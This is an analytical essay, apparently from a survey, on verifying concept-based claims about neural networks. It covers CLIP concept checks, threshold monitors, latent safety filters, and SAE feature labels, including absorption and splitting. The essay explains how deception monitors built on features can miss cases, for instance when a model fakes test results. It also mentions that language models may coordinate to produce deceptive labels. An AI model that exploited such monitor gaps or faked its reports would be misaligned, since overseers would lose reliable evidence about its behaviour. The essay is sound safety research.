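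Mangal and colleagues offered two safeguards. They checked statistically that rep agrees with human understanding, and they verified only concepts that CLIP represents well.

The statistical check measured how often each strength predicate held on test images of its class. For trucks and cars, most rates were high, except for predicates involving "text". The paper describes this as strong evidence that CLIP's concept vectors are of high quality. The rates were similar when the scores came from ResNet18 through the fitted map.

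This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any vector that separates vehicles from animals would rank wheels above ears on nearly every truck, even if it had nothing to do with wheels. A better test would compare trucks whose wheels are visible with trucks whose wheels are hidden. RIVAL10 has the per-image attribute labels this test needs, but Mangal and colleagues wanted a procedure that works without them.

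A low rate is also ambiguous, because either rep or the classifier could cause it. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same models in a follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, and took low rates for "text" to mean that ResNet18 struggles to identify text in images. But CLIP's own scores were also poor for "text" in the 2024 experiments, so the caption vector is at least as likely a cause.

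Separate evidence shows that CLIP can be poor at recognizing concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared concept labels from several vision-language models with expert annotations. On Shapes3d, a set of simple rendered scenes, even the best model, CLIP, had precision and recall barely above 30%. The models did much better on photographs of birds. Ranking wheels above ears for an image of a truck is easier than deciding whether a concept is present, so these figures probably overstate the error in Con_spec. But they suggest that a developer has to test rep again for each new set of images and concepts.

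### Keeping only the properties that already held

Before running the solver, Mangal and colleagues dropped every strength predicate that held on 95% or less of the training images. They reasoned that the remaining predicates were more likely to be meaningful and to hold. In the CLIP experiment, this left 37 of the 72 truck predicates and 32 of the 45 car predicates.

The filter makes verification a weaker test of the classifier. Suppose ResNet18 recognized some trucks by the road under them, so wheels > ears failed on one truck image in ten. A developer would want to know this, but the filter would remove the property before the solver ran. The filter removes predicates that fail because the classifier is bad along with those that fail because rep is bad, and the procedure does not distinguish between them. The filter does not weaken the proofs, because a property that holds on 96% of training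 images can still fail somewhere in the box, and most did.

A developer who did the same with safety features would verify only those that behaved as expected on known data, and would prove nothing about the concepts where the model behaved strangely. The developer could avoid this by validating rep on labelled images without involving the classifier, and then running the solver on every predicate whose concepts passed, including those the classifier often violates.

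### Where the two models disagree

Mangal and colleagues show that the fitted map is not exact, because M·e(x) + d differs from CLIP's vector for some images. For one photograph of a plane, CLIP recognized the plane but ResNet18 predicted a ship. When the researchers gave CLIP's classifier the mapped ResNet18 embedding instead of CLIP's own vector, it also predicted a ship.

Hu and colleagues found that ResNet18 misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test images, and that CLIP classified 145 of these correctly. For 61 of the 145, CLIP's classifier gave the mapped embedding a different class from the one it gave the image itself. They attributed these 61 errors to ResNet18's earlier layers and the other 84 to its last layer. This attribution assumes that the map is accurate, since an inaccurate map would produce the same disagreement.

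They tested the method by deliberately damaging the network. When they randomized some weights throughout the earlier layers, the method attributed 4,271 of 4,676 errors to those layers. When they damaged the last layer, it correctly attributed 4,571 of 4,672 errors to that layer. But when they damaged a single block within the earlier layers, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the last layer. The concept scores could therefore locate widespread damage but not damage confined to one block.

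Hu and colleagues also found that the classifier and the concept scores can go wrong together. They altered the test images imperceptibly, and one type of alteration reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero. Most of the truck predicates held for the altered images that ResNet18 classified as trucks, although none of them showed a truck. The alteration had shifted the embedding towards trucks, and the concept scores come from the same embedding. To someone who checked "predicts truck, and wheels > ears", the wrong prediction would have looked justified.

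Some of the altered images were still detectable because comparisons irrelevant to trucks gave more random results. A detector based on the whole pattern caught 68% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 21% of clean ones.

### Searching for violations

A developer can also search for inputs that break a property and retrain on them, without attempting a proof. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed this for rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They criticized CLIP's similarity scores for blurring close terms such as "circle" and "octagon", and instead read each concept with a probe on the classifier's own layers. They then gave the rule a truth value between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the image, so that a standard attack can adjust the pixels to lower it.

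The rule can fail because the classifier misses a stop sign or because a probe wrongly detects red or an octagon, so finding a violation does not identify the faulty part. The same is true of the solver's counterexamples. Dankworth and Schwalbe expected the probes to be the easier target because they are noisy.

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, tested the idea on handwritten digits, traffic signs and code. In one experiment, they pasted a small coloured rectangle into the images for each class of traffic sign, so that a model could learn the rectangle and ignore the sign. One network trained on these images scored 0.13 out of 1 on the original data. Retraining it on rule-breaking examples raised this to 0.94, but retraining on ordinary adversarial examples raised it to 0.93, so most of the improvement came from adversarial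 retraining in general. The score of a language model that looks for security flaws in code rose from 0.57 to 0.59, well within the variation between runs.

Dankworth and colleagues decided against using the share of satisfied rules as their main measure. A rule of the form "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" is true whenever the "if" part is false, so a model whose probes never detect red or octagons always satisfies it. Likewise, a safety rule such as "whenever the deception feature fires, the system withholds the answer" is always satisfied if the feature is broken and never fires.

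### Thresholds that define the concept

Con_spec avoids thresholds by comparing two concepts. A safety monitor usually has to detect whether a single concept is present, which requires a threshold. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built such monitors for robots in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. An engineer defines a concept by supplying reference images, such as images of an empty gripper. The concept counts as present when the embedding of the current camera image lies within a distance ε of the nearest reference. Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" then combine concepts into rules about sequences of events.

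In one of their examples, the distances over four time steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and ε is 0.409. The rule "always not holding" fails at the fourth step, when the gripper has in fact grasped the object. If ε were 0.43, the rule would hold for the same four images. The reference images don't determine which value matches the English phrase, so somebody has to label recorded runs and choose ε to fit the labels.

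Kapoor and colleagues choose ε in two ways. The first is the value that best balances missed cases against false alarms on the labelled runs. The second is a looser value that guarantees a chosen hit rate, which is safer when misses are worse than false alarms. On a simulated car, the looser value raised the hit rate from 0.83 to 0.93, but the share of detections that were correct fell from 0.87 to 0.79.

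The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble the labelled ones. Calibration also can't help if the embedding barely separates cases where the concept is present from cases where it is absent. In recordings of real robots, the monitor put the phases of a task in the right order in four of five episodes, and failed in the one where the phases overlapped in the embedding.

### When the embedding lacks the information

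The extreme case is an embedding that contains none of the safety-relevant information. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) analyses this case for controllers that keep a robot safe by using a compressed description of its physical state, the *latent* state.

In their example, the physical state has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and the latent state z contains only x₁. The system is safe as long as h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is at least zero. (Their version multiplies x₂ by a constant, set here to 1.) The controller does nothing, x₁ stays at 0, and x₂ grows exponentially from its starting value without affecting x₁.

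In one run, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, so h is always 1. In another, x₂ starts at 0.01 and equals 0.01·eᵗ at time t, so h falls below zero at about t = 4.6 and keeps falling. The latent state and the control input are 0 throughout both runs, so a monitor that reads only those two quantities must give the same output for the safe run and the unsafe one, whatever its design and however much history it stores. A model that predicts the latent state makes no errors in either run, so checking its predictions gives no warning.

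Here, a *certificate* is a function φ of the latent state that never exceeds the true safety value h. The example has no certificate, because φ(0) would have to lie below a quantity that decreases without bound.

This impossibility result requires that x₂ leave no trace in the latent state, grow by itself, and keep reducing safety as it grows. If x₂ influenced x₁, a monitor could infer x₂ from the movement of x₁. If x₂ shrank, the possible harm would be limited. If the harm levelled off as x₂ grew, a certificate could use the worst-case value. But even a valid certificate would be useless if every latent state could correspond to some unsafe physical state, because φ would then have to be negative everywhere and could never certify anything as safe.

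A certificate does transfer to the physical system when the hidden variation in safety is limited. Mootz and colleagues pick one reference state for each latent state and define D as the most by which h can fall below its reference value among the physical states that share that latent state. If φ does not exceed h at the reference states, then:

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D

In a stable version of the example, φ is 0.5 and D is 0.4, so the true safety value is at least 0.1. Errors in the latent model lower this bound further. For linear systems, under some technical conditions, D is finite if and only if every hidden component that affects safety decays to zero.

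They also trained encoders, the networks that produce the latent state, for a cart that balances a pole on a track. Thirty had an extra training objective that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state, and thirty did not. The estimated D distinguished the better encoders, with a median of 0.03 for those with the extra objective and 0.80 for those without it. The latent model's error did not, and was on average slightly larger for those with the extra objective. The bound computed from D left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra objective and for none of the 29 usable encoders without it. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the difference concerns what a designer could certify. The estimates of D come from samples and are not proofs.

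An SAE also compresses activations, and if an honest answer and a misleading one end up with the same feature values, no rule over those values can separate them. A proof about the features would treat the two answers as one case. Unlike the robot's monitor, developers can still read the original activation. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses an SAE's reconstruction to bound a language model's average loss, but that bound is not specific to any one concept. The remedy that worked for the cart needed its true position at every training step, so applying it to deception would require activations with reliable labels for when the model was deceiving.

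## How accurate automatic feature labels are

Mangal and colleagues had to assume that CLIP's vector for "wheels" represented wheels. Researchers who use an SAE must similarly assume that the label describes the feature correctly. A label amounts to a prediction about which texts make the feature fire, so researchers can score the label by comparing that prediction with the feature's actual values.

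### How researchers score a label

Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure that most later work builds on in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had one language model describe a single neuron and another guess the neuron's activations from that description, a step they called *simulation*.

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested these descriptions more strictly. They took a description to mean that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept, and only on those. By that standard, even the highest-confidence descriptions from Bills and colleagues had high error rates. A safety claim based on a feature never firing depends on the "all" part, because a feature that misses some texts about a concept can stay inactive when the concept is present.

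Later researchers moved from neurons to SAE features and added scores based on yes-or-no questions, with detection for whole passages and fuzzing for marked tokens. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used both, along with an embedding score, which compares vector representations of the label and the passages without a judging model. In generation scoring, a language model writes new texts from the label, and researchers check whether the feature fires on them.

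Each score misses some errors. Bills and colleagues sorted a neuron's values into bins relative to its maximum. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that one extreme value then squeezes the others into a few bins. If a feature reaches 100 on one token and stays between 1 and 9 everywhere else, a scale from 0 to 10 records the other values as 0 or 1. The score then barely tests whether the label explains the difference between weak and strong responses.

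Scores on yes-or-no questions depend heavily on which texts the test includes. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about one token in 10,000. A random sample will probably contain neither, so a judge who always answers "does not fire" gets everything right, and the label "Socrates" looks perfect. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by including passages on which the feature did fire, which would show that the label misses Los Angeles. But their other passages are random, which hides a different error.

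Zhang and Wang's own test shows a model three texts on which a feature has low, medium and high values, and asks it to rank them using only the feature's label. They tried it on 80 synthetic features, pairing each correct label with a false one that swapped the high and middle responses. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, compared with 67 for binned simulation and at most 22 for yes-or-no scoring. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model got the exact order 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for the largest share of activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The features a reader will meet most often therefore have slightly worse labels. This test, too, chooses its texts by the feature's values and doesn't search for texts that match the label.

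### Label precision is the feature's hit rate

A label's *precision* is how often the feature fires on texts that match the label. Its *recall* is how often the label matches texts on which the feature fires.

If a feature is labelled "deception", the label's precision is the share of texts containing deception that make the feature fire, which is the feature's hit rate for deception. The label's recall is the share of the feature's firings in which deception is present, and the remaining firings are false alarms.

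Precision and recall are easy to confuse because they swap when someone uses the feature as a detector. An engineer with a deception detector calls its hit rate "recall", because the detector is used to predict the concept. The labelling literature calls the same quantity "precision", because the label is used to predict when the feature fires. The two numbers are equal only if they are computed over the same units, such as tokens or whole episodes, and with the same definition of "deception".

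Suppose a feature responds to forged documents. A language model reads some of the passages on which it fires and labels it "deception". In a collection of a million texts, 1,000 contain deception of some sort:

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains deception | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |
| Text contains no deception | 2 | 998,998 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

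The label's recall is 98%, because 98 of the 100 texts on which the feature fires are deceptive. Anyone who inspects only those texts will conclude that the label is good. But its precision is 9.8%, because the feature fires on only 98 of the 1,000 deceptive texts.

A detection test would not reveal this. The usual detection score averages the judge's accuracy on texts where the feature fires and its accuracy on texts where it is silent. A judge who applied the label perfectly would be right on 98% of the first group and 99.9% of the second, and would score about 99%. The 902 misses barely lower the score because they are spread over almost a million silent texts. A test that used 100 random silent texts would include none of the misses more than nine times in ten.

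The mistake changes the bound in Grosse's type of safety case, p ≤ 3/(n·h). With the true hit rate of 0.098, a million silent episodes give an upper bound on deception of about 31 episodes in a million. Using 98% instead would give about 3 in a million.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares detection and fuzzing to recall, and generation to precision. Slightly broad labels do well on detection and fuzzing, and slightly narrow ones do well on generation. This follows from how the tests choose their texts. Estimating how often a feature fires when the concept is present requires starting from texts that contain the concept. None of the three scores that Kim and colleagues use does this. A generation test does, using texts written by a language model. In the forgery example, the feature would not fire on about nine in ten of those texts if they resembled the deception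 in the collection.

### Why labels come out too broad

Labelling models are given many examples of a feature firing and few near misses, so their labels tend to leave out conditions for firing. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset happens to follow "Hello", the label will probably mention only "Tom". It will get a perfect score because the scoring texts come from the same dataset, even though the feature won't fire on most occurrences of "Tom" in other text.

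That project included an informal check of how common the problem was. Language models turned some features' labels into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns, and the researchers compared the matches with where each feature fired. Roughly half of the labels had an F1 score of at least 99.5%. F1 combines precision and recall, and at 99.5% neither can be below 99%. The other half were too broad to varying degrees.

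These features were probably easier to label than most. Many of the project's most useful ones respond to a single word such as "thorough", or to formatting such as double colons after a bold heading. A search pattern can capture those, but nobody can write one for deception. Near-perfect labels are therefore likely to be rarer among the features a safety case would need.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, ran generation tests on two layers of each of three open models. They started with GPT-4o-mini's labels, the defaults on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Texts written from these labels triggered the feature only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on the model and layer. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19% to 56%, and labels by GPT-5 did about as well.

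Two of their cases show how a plausible label can fail completely:

- The default label for one feature in Gemma-2-9B was about coding syntax and web development. A sentence about an HTML template, written from that label, gave a value of 0. The feature responds to the core library of one programming language, Dart, and a sentence about that library gave 135.5.
- GPT-5 labelled a feature in Llama-3.1-8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence full of such verbs gave 0. The feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and a list of such titles gave 12.4.

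The second label, which He and colleagues treat as a hallucination, is easier to see as another label that is too broad, since "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s". Both labels would fit the text on which the feature fires, but the feature would not fire on nearly everything else they describe. Both successful sentences also produced activations above the highest value that Neuronpedia had on record for the feature (80.6 and 3.0), so the labelling models had probably not seen the strongest triggers.

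The 16% to 38% range is the closest thing in this literature to a measured hit rate for ordinary labels, but it is rough. A language model asked for examples of a concept writes typical ones, and real cases may be less typical. Its examples can also be too short. When Boggust and colleagues asked people to write phrases from a label for days of the week, many wrote just "Monday" or similar, and the feature barely responded because it needed a full sentence. Some of the failures in He and colleagues' tests may have the same cause.

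High scores carry some information. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* used a Gemini model to rewrite documents to remove whatever a feature's label described, then measured how far that feature's value moved compared with other features. In one set-up, using all features, the target feature moved by 0.25 and the others by 0.22, so the labels were of little use as instructions. With only labels scoring above 0.7, the figures were 0.63 and 0.27. This filter widened the gap in all six set-ups. A high-scoring label therefore usually names something that makes the feature fire, but the score doesn't measure how much else the label covers.

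### How often people find labels wrong

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, using Neuronpedia's labels as the answer key. A judging model compared each new description with the existing label. The researchers then examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero. In 43.5% of these cases, the existing label described the feature's examples partly or wholly incorrectly. The trained model was clearly wrong in about 27%, and the judging model was wrong in 11%. In the remaining 18%, the feature fired too rarely for anyone to describe it well. Because the sample included only descriptions that had scored zero, 43.5% is not the overall error rate of Neuronpedia's labels.

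One feature, for instance, fires on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labeled it as technical terms about computational processes. The trained model labeled it as phrases that indicate comparison or contrast, and that label scored zero.

The 43.5% is a share of the worst disagreements, not of all labels. If one description in ten scored zero, this analysis would have found bad labels on only about 4% of features. The analysis misses a bad label when both descriptions are wrong in the same way, because the judging model counts that as a success. This can happen if the trained model picked up errors from the Neuronpedia labels it learned from.

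Kim and colleagues inspected a whole dictionary, the 16,384 features of an SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three interpretability researchers each sorted the features into five classes:

- *Well-explained*: the label matches the pattern in the feature's examples.
- *Missed syntax*: the label leaves out a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending.
- *Missed context*: the label leaves out a shared topic, domain or tone.
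- *Noisy activation*: the examples have no coherent pattern to describe.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta" and another on "state".

The experts classed 45% to 51% of the features as well-explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. Missed syntax and missed context together made up 5% to 9%. Labels in both categories leave out a condition, so they are too broad, like those in the forgery example. Incoherent splitting made up less than half a percent, although the experts looked for it only among pairs of features with similar directions.

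These proportions are rough, and the estimate that a little under half the labels are adequate could easily be off by ten points or more. Each expert judged only about 90 to 110 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the other 16,000 or so. One of the researchers, with help from a language model, then made a reference set of 233 features. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the five classes equally, the experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 for agreement with the reference set, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The experts disagreed mainly over how strict to be in calling a feature noisy.

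The result about automatic scores is more worrying for a developer. Kim and colleagues also ran the sorting with score thresholds in place of human judgment, and 58% of the features labeled noisy in the reference set passed as well-explained. A noisy feature has no concept behind it, so when it is inactive, that is not evidence about any concept. Of the three experts, one ignored the scores, another said they had hardly influenced any decision, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment because of them.

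Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. This is a reason to have people check at least the features a model's safety case depends on when the developer has used that same model to label and score them.

### Chance matches in a large dictionary

A developer who wants a deception feature usually searches the dictionary for the feature that best separates deceptive texts from honest ones. An ordinary significance test does not screen out coincidental matches. In a dictionary of 32,768 features unrelated to deception, about 328 would pass at the 1% level, and language models can write fluent labels for all of them.

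Searching also inflates the hit rate of a feature that is partly right. Suppose 1,000 features each fire on half of all deceptive texts, and the developer tests them on the same 20 texts. The best of them will probably fire on at least 17, a hit rate of 85% or more, even though its true rate is 50%. Testing the chosen feature on fresh texts removes this bias and takes little work compared with the rest of a safety case.

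Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposed controlling false discoveries with *knockoffs*, a method from statistics. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each feature, generate a fake one that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features. The generator never sees which texts belong to which class, so the fake can't carry any extra information about the class.
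2. Train one classifier to predict the class from the real and fake features together.
3. For each feature j, compute Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on the real feature and β̃ⱼ its weight on the fake.
4. Keep the features with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) is at most q.

A feature unrelated to the class is as likely to score below its fake as above it. The number of features that score far below their fakes therefore estimates how many unrelated features score far above theirs by chance, and q limits the expected share of unrelated features among those kept.

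Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had marked as positive or negative. From a dictionary of 32,768 features, he took the 512 with the highest average activation and set q to 0.1. The procedure kept 129 features with a threshold of 0.158, which means that at most 11 of the 512 scored lower than their fakes by 0.158 or more.

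The paper claims somewhat more than its method supports. It says researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false, but the guarantee limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, not the share in any one set. It also says the other 75% of the features carry no information about sentiment, which doesn't follow, because the method doesn't limit missed discoveries. The guarantee is also only approximate here, because the fake features are drawn from a normal distribution, while real feature values are never negative and are often exactly zero.

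Starting with the most active features is a bigger problem for a concept like deception. A feature for harmful intent should almost never fire in ordinary text, so this filter would remove it before the test began. Enkhbayar suggests testing groups of features first and then looking within the promising groups, which might help.

A feature can be related to a concept and still miss most examples of it. The third-strongest feature in Enkhbayar's results fires on only 5.2% of the sentences. If about half the sentences are positive and half negative, it can fire on at most about a tenth of either kind. Knockoffs would correctly select the feature as related to sentiment, but a monitor built on it would miss at least about nine in ten of the sentences it was meant to catch.

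### What better labels can fix

Boggust and colleagues wrote labels in a small formal language instead of free text. A label in this language combines exact strings, variants of a word, and categories such as "colour" or "time", and can restrict them to a context. Under the standard scores, these labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for one common method. They were also more repeatable. Given different samples of a feature's examples, the labelling model wrote an identical label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two free-text methods.

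Formal labels also made conditions harder to overlook. One ordinary label described references to time in the "p.m." format, and a participant in the user study took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". The formal label specified a time followed by the exact string "p.m.", and everyone included it. The 24 participants did as well or better with formal labels on 9 of 12 features. But a formal label can make a condition explicit only if the labelling model has detected it. One feature fires on the names of famous musicians, but its label was the category "musician", which wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it.

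Other researchers improve labels by testing them against the feature. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them against the SAE and revises them. This method also suits features that respond to several unrelated things. He and colleagues trained a model to write better labels. The model proposes several labels for each feature, another model writes texts from each label, and training favours the label whose texts produce the highest feature value. Texts written from the trained model's labels triggered the features 27% to 58% of the time, a higher rate than for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in all six comparisons. In most of the comparisons, about half the texts still failed to trigger the feature.

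This training could also make labels too narrow. The reward is the highest value that any of the texts produces, so for a feature that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, the label "Socrates" could earn the full reward. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale, since the labels also got better at matching the texts that activate each feature. For a developer who treats a feature's not firing as evidence that something is absent, an overly narrow label is the safer mistake, because the feature covers more than its label describes.

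Li and colleagues' trained models scored slightly higher than the labels they had learned from, at 45.6 out of 100 against 43.3 in simulation. But the simulating model had also learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so the comparison isn't fully independent of them. Both scores are low, which means that even the better descriptions predict the features' values only loosely.

A better label can show a developer what a feature responds to, but it doesn't change when the feature fires. Suppose someone relabels the forgery feature "forged documents", and 110 texts in the collection fit the new label. If the feature fires on 98 of them, the label's precision rises from 9.8% to 89%. The feature still fires on only 9.8% of the deceptive texts, and the claim that it never fires now covers only forgery. To make claims about the other 902 deceptive texts, the developer would need features that fire on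 them, and the dictionary may not have any.

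## Features that stay silent when their concept is present

The forgery feature missed most deceptive texts because its label was too broad. A feature can also miss cases that fit its label exactly, and its examples may not show this. The best-documented case involves spelling, where anyone can check whether the concept is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, represents the first letter of a word.

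In one published SAE for an early layer of this model, feature 6510 fires on words starting with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. In one test prompt, it fired on every S word except "short". The model can spell "short", and a probe on the same activations correctly classifies it as an S word, so the activations contain the information even though the feature doesn't fire.

A different feature, number 1085, fires on "short" and on variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds roughly as much "starts with S" to the activation as the general feature would have. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by setting feature 1085 to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other feature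 did. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

In *feature absorption*, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general feature should cover. For example, a general feature might activate on most words that start with S but stay silent on a few that have their own features. A developer who read the general feature's examples would label it "starts with S" and have no reason to doubt the label. Suppose a dictionary has a general deception feature, and a narrower feature for faked test results has absorbed those cases. A developer who watches only the general feature will then see no activation when a model fakes its test results.

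### Why training rewards the gap

Absorption follows from the training loss. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for "starts with S" and the second for "is the word 'short'". Then "sun" has the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1) because it also starts with S. "Starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child, since the child never occurs without the parent.

Two dictionaries can represent these words perfectly:

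- In the *separate* dictionary, the features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). On "short", both fire with a value of 1.
- In the *absorbing* dictionary, the features have directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). On "short", only the second fires, with a value of 1. The first has encoder weights (1, −1), so it computes 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which sums each feature's value times the length of its direction. On "short", the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the separate dictionary and √2, or about 1.41, for the absorbing one. On "sun", it is 1 for both. For a text with 20 ordinary S words and 5 occurrences of "short", the totals are 30 and 27.1, so training will favor the absorbing dictionary, whose S feature is silent on "short".

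Chanin and colleagues proved the general result for a simpler penalty that ignores the length of the direction. Absorption lowers this penalty in proportion to the degree of absorption and to how often the child occurs. A top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its training also favors absorption, because absorption uses one of the k places instead of two and leaves the other free to improve the reconstruction.

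They also trained an SAE on synthetic data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one accurate feature for each. They then let one concept (the child) occur only together with another (the parent) and changed nothing else. The parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present, while the features for the two unrelated concepts stayed accurate.

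In messier data, a feature may fire weakly instead of staying silent. When the parent concept varied in strength, its feature fired at 1.00 on the parent alone but at 0.22 when the child was also present. With both present, the value fell to 0.12 when the parent was at 90% strength and to zero at 75%. A developer who raises a feature's threshold to avoid false alarms will also discard these weak responses. Even when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent's feature fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

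The argument applies to any general concept with a more specific one that usually accompanies it, as long as the dictionary has room for both. Deception and its forms are an example. The general deception feature is most at risk of staying silent on forms that are common enough in the SAE's training data to have their own feature.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues compared features with a probe in four steps:

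1. They trained a probe to recognize each first letter from the model's activations.
2. For each letter, they found the features that best detect it, adding another feature as long as it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. They collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of those features were silent.
4. They estimated the effect of ablating each other feature on these words. A word counted as a case of absorption if one feature had a clearly larger effect than all the rest and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's.

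The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. It is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out words where two features share the absorbed concept and words where the main feature fires weakly. The method also stops working after about layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating features on the original word changes nothing.

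Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and others they trained on Llama and Qwen models. No feature performed as well as the probe. The letter features had few false alarms but low hit rates in the sparsest SAEs, and high hit rates but many false alarms in the densest. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, which is a problem for a developer who may want a larger dictionary to capture more concepts.

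*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports absorption rates for more recent dictionaries of 65,536 features. The average over five training runs was 19% on Gemma-2-2B, 15% on Llama-3-8B and below 1% on Qwen3-8B, so a rate measured on one model does not reliably predict the rate on another.

Like a hit rate averaged over lies and omissions, an average absorption rate doesn't show which cases the feature misses. The general feature misses particular words and is likely to miss them each time they appear. A general deception feature could therefore have a hit rate close to zero on a model that usually deceives in a way that a more specific feature has absorbed.

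Absorption also interferes with ablation. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named for a word by setting the feature for the true letter to zero and activating the feature for a different letter. The model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. A developer who switches off a general deception feature may likewise leave the absorbed forms of deception intact.

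### One concept spread over several features

In feature splitting, no single feature covers the whole concept, but each part may be easy to recognize. Another Gemma SAE has one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both detects L words with an F1 score about 0.08 higher than one that uses either alone. Chanin and colleagues did not consider this necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to find.

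Feature splitting weakens claims based on a feature's silence. If a feature for the letter L splits into uppercase and lowercase features, the lowercase one can stay at zero throughout a text full of capital Ls. Suppose a small dictionary has one deception feature with a hit rate of 60%, and in a larger dictionary it splits into six features that each catch a different 10% of cases. A developer who monitors only the best-matching deception feature in the larger dictionary will catch 10%. The bound on deception is then six times weaker than it was with the small dictionary, and the silence of that feature gives no information about the cases the other five would catch.

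There doesn't seem to be a correct dictionary size that would let a developer avoid this. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs converge on a unique and complete list of basic features. They compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and found that features in larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. An earlier use of this method broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

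The features available to monitor therefore depend partly on a setting that the developer chose. For the same model and the same texts, the safety claim "No feature labelled deception fired" can be true in one dictionary and false in another.

Which features an SAE learns also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites this result along with one from Leask and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues list instability across training runs among the known failure modes of SAEs. A developer who retrains an SAE from a different random starting point therefore can't assume that the new SAE has a counterpart to the old deception feature, or that a counterpart would miss the same cases.

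Some concepts need several features however the developer trains the SAE. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs. A feature *detects* the concept if it fires on all of those inputs, and *separates* it if it also fires on no others. Detection alone is easy, since even a feature that always fires detects every concept. A feature in a standard ReLU SAE fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that it can therefore separate a concept only if the region spanned by the concept's inputs does not touch the region spanned by all other inputs.

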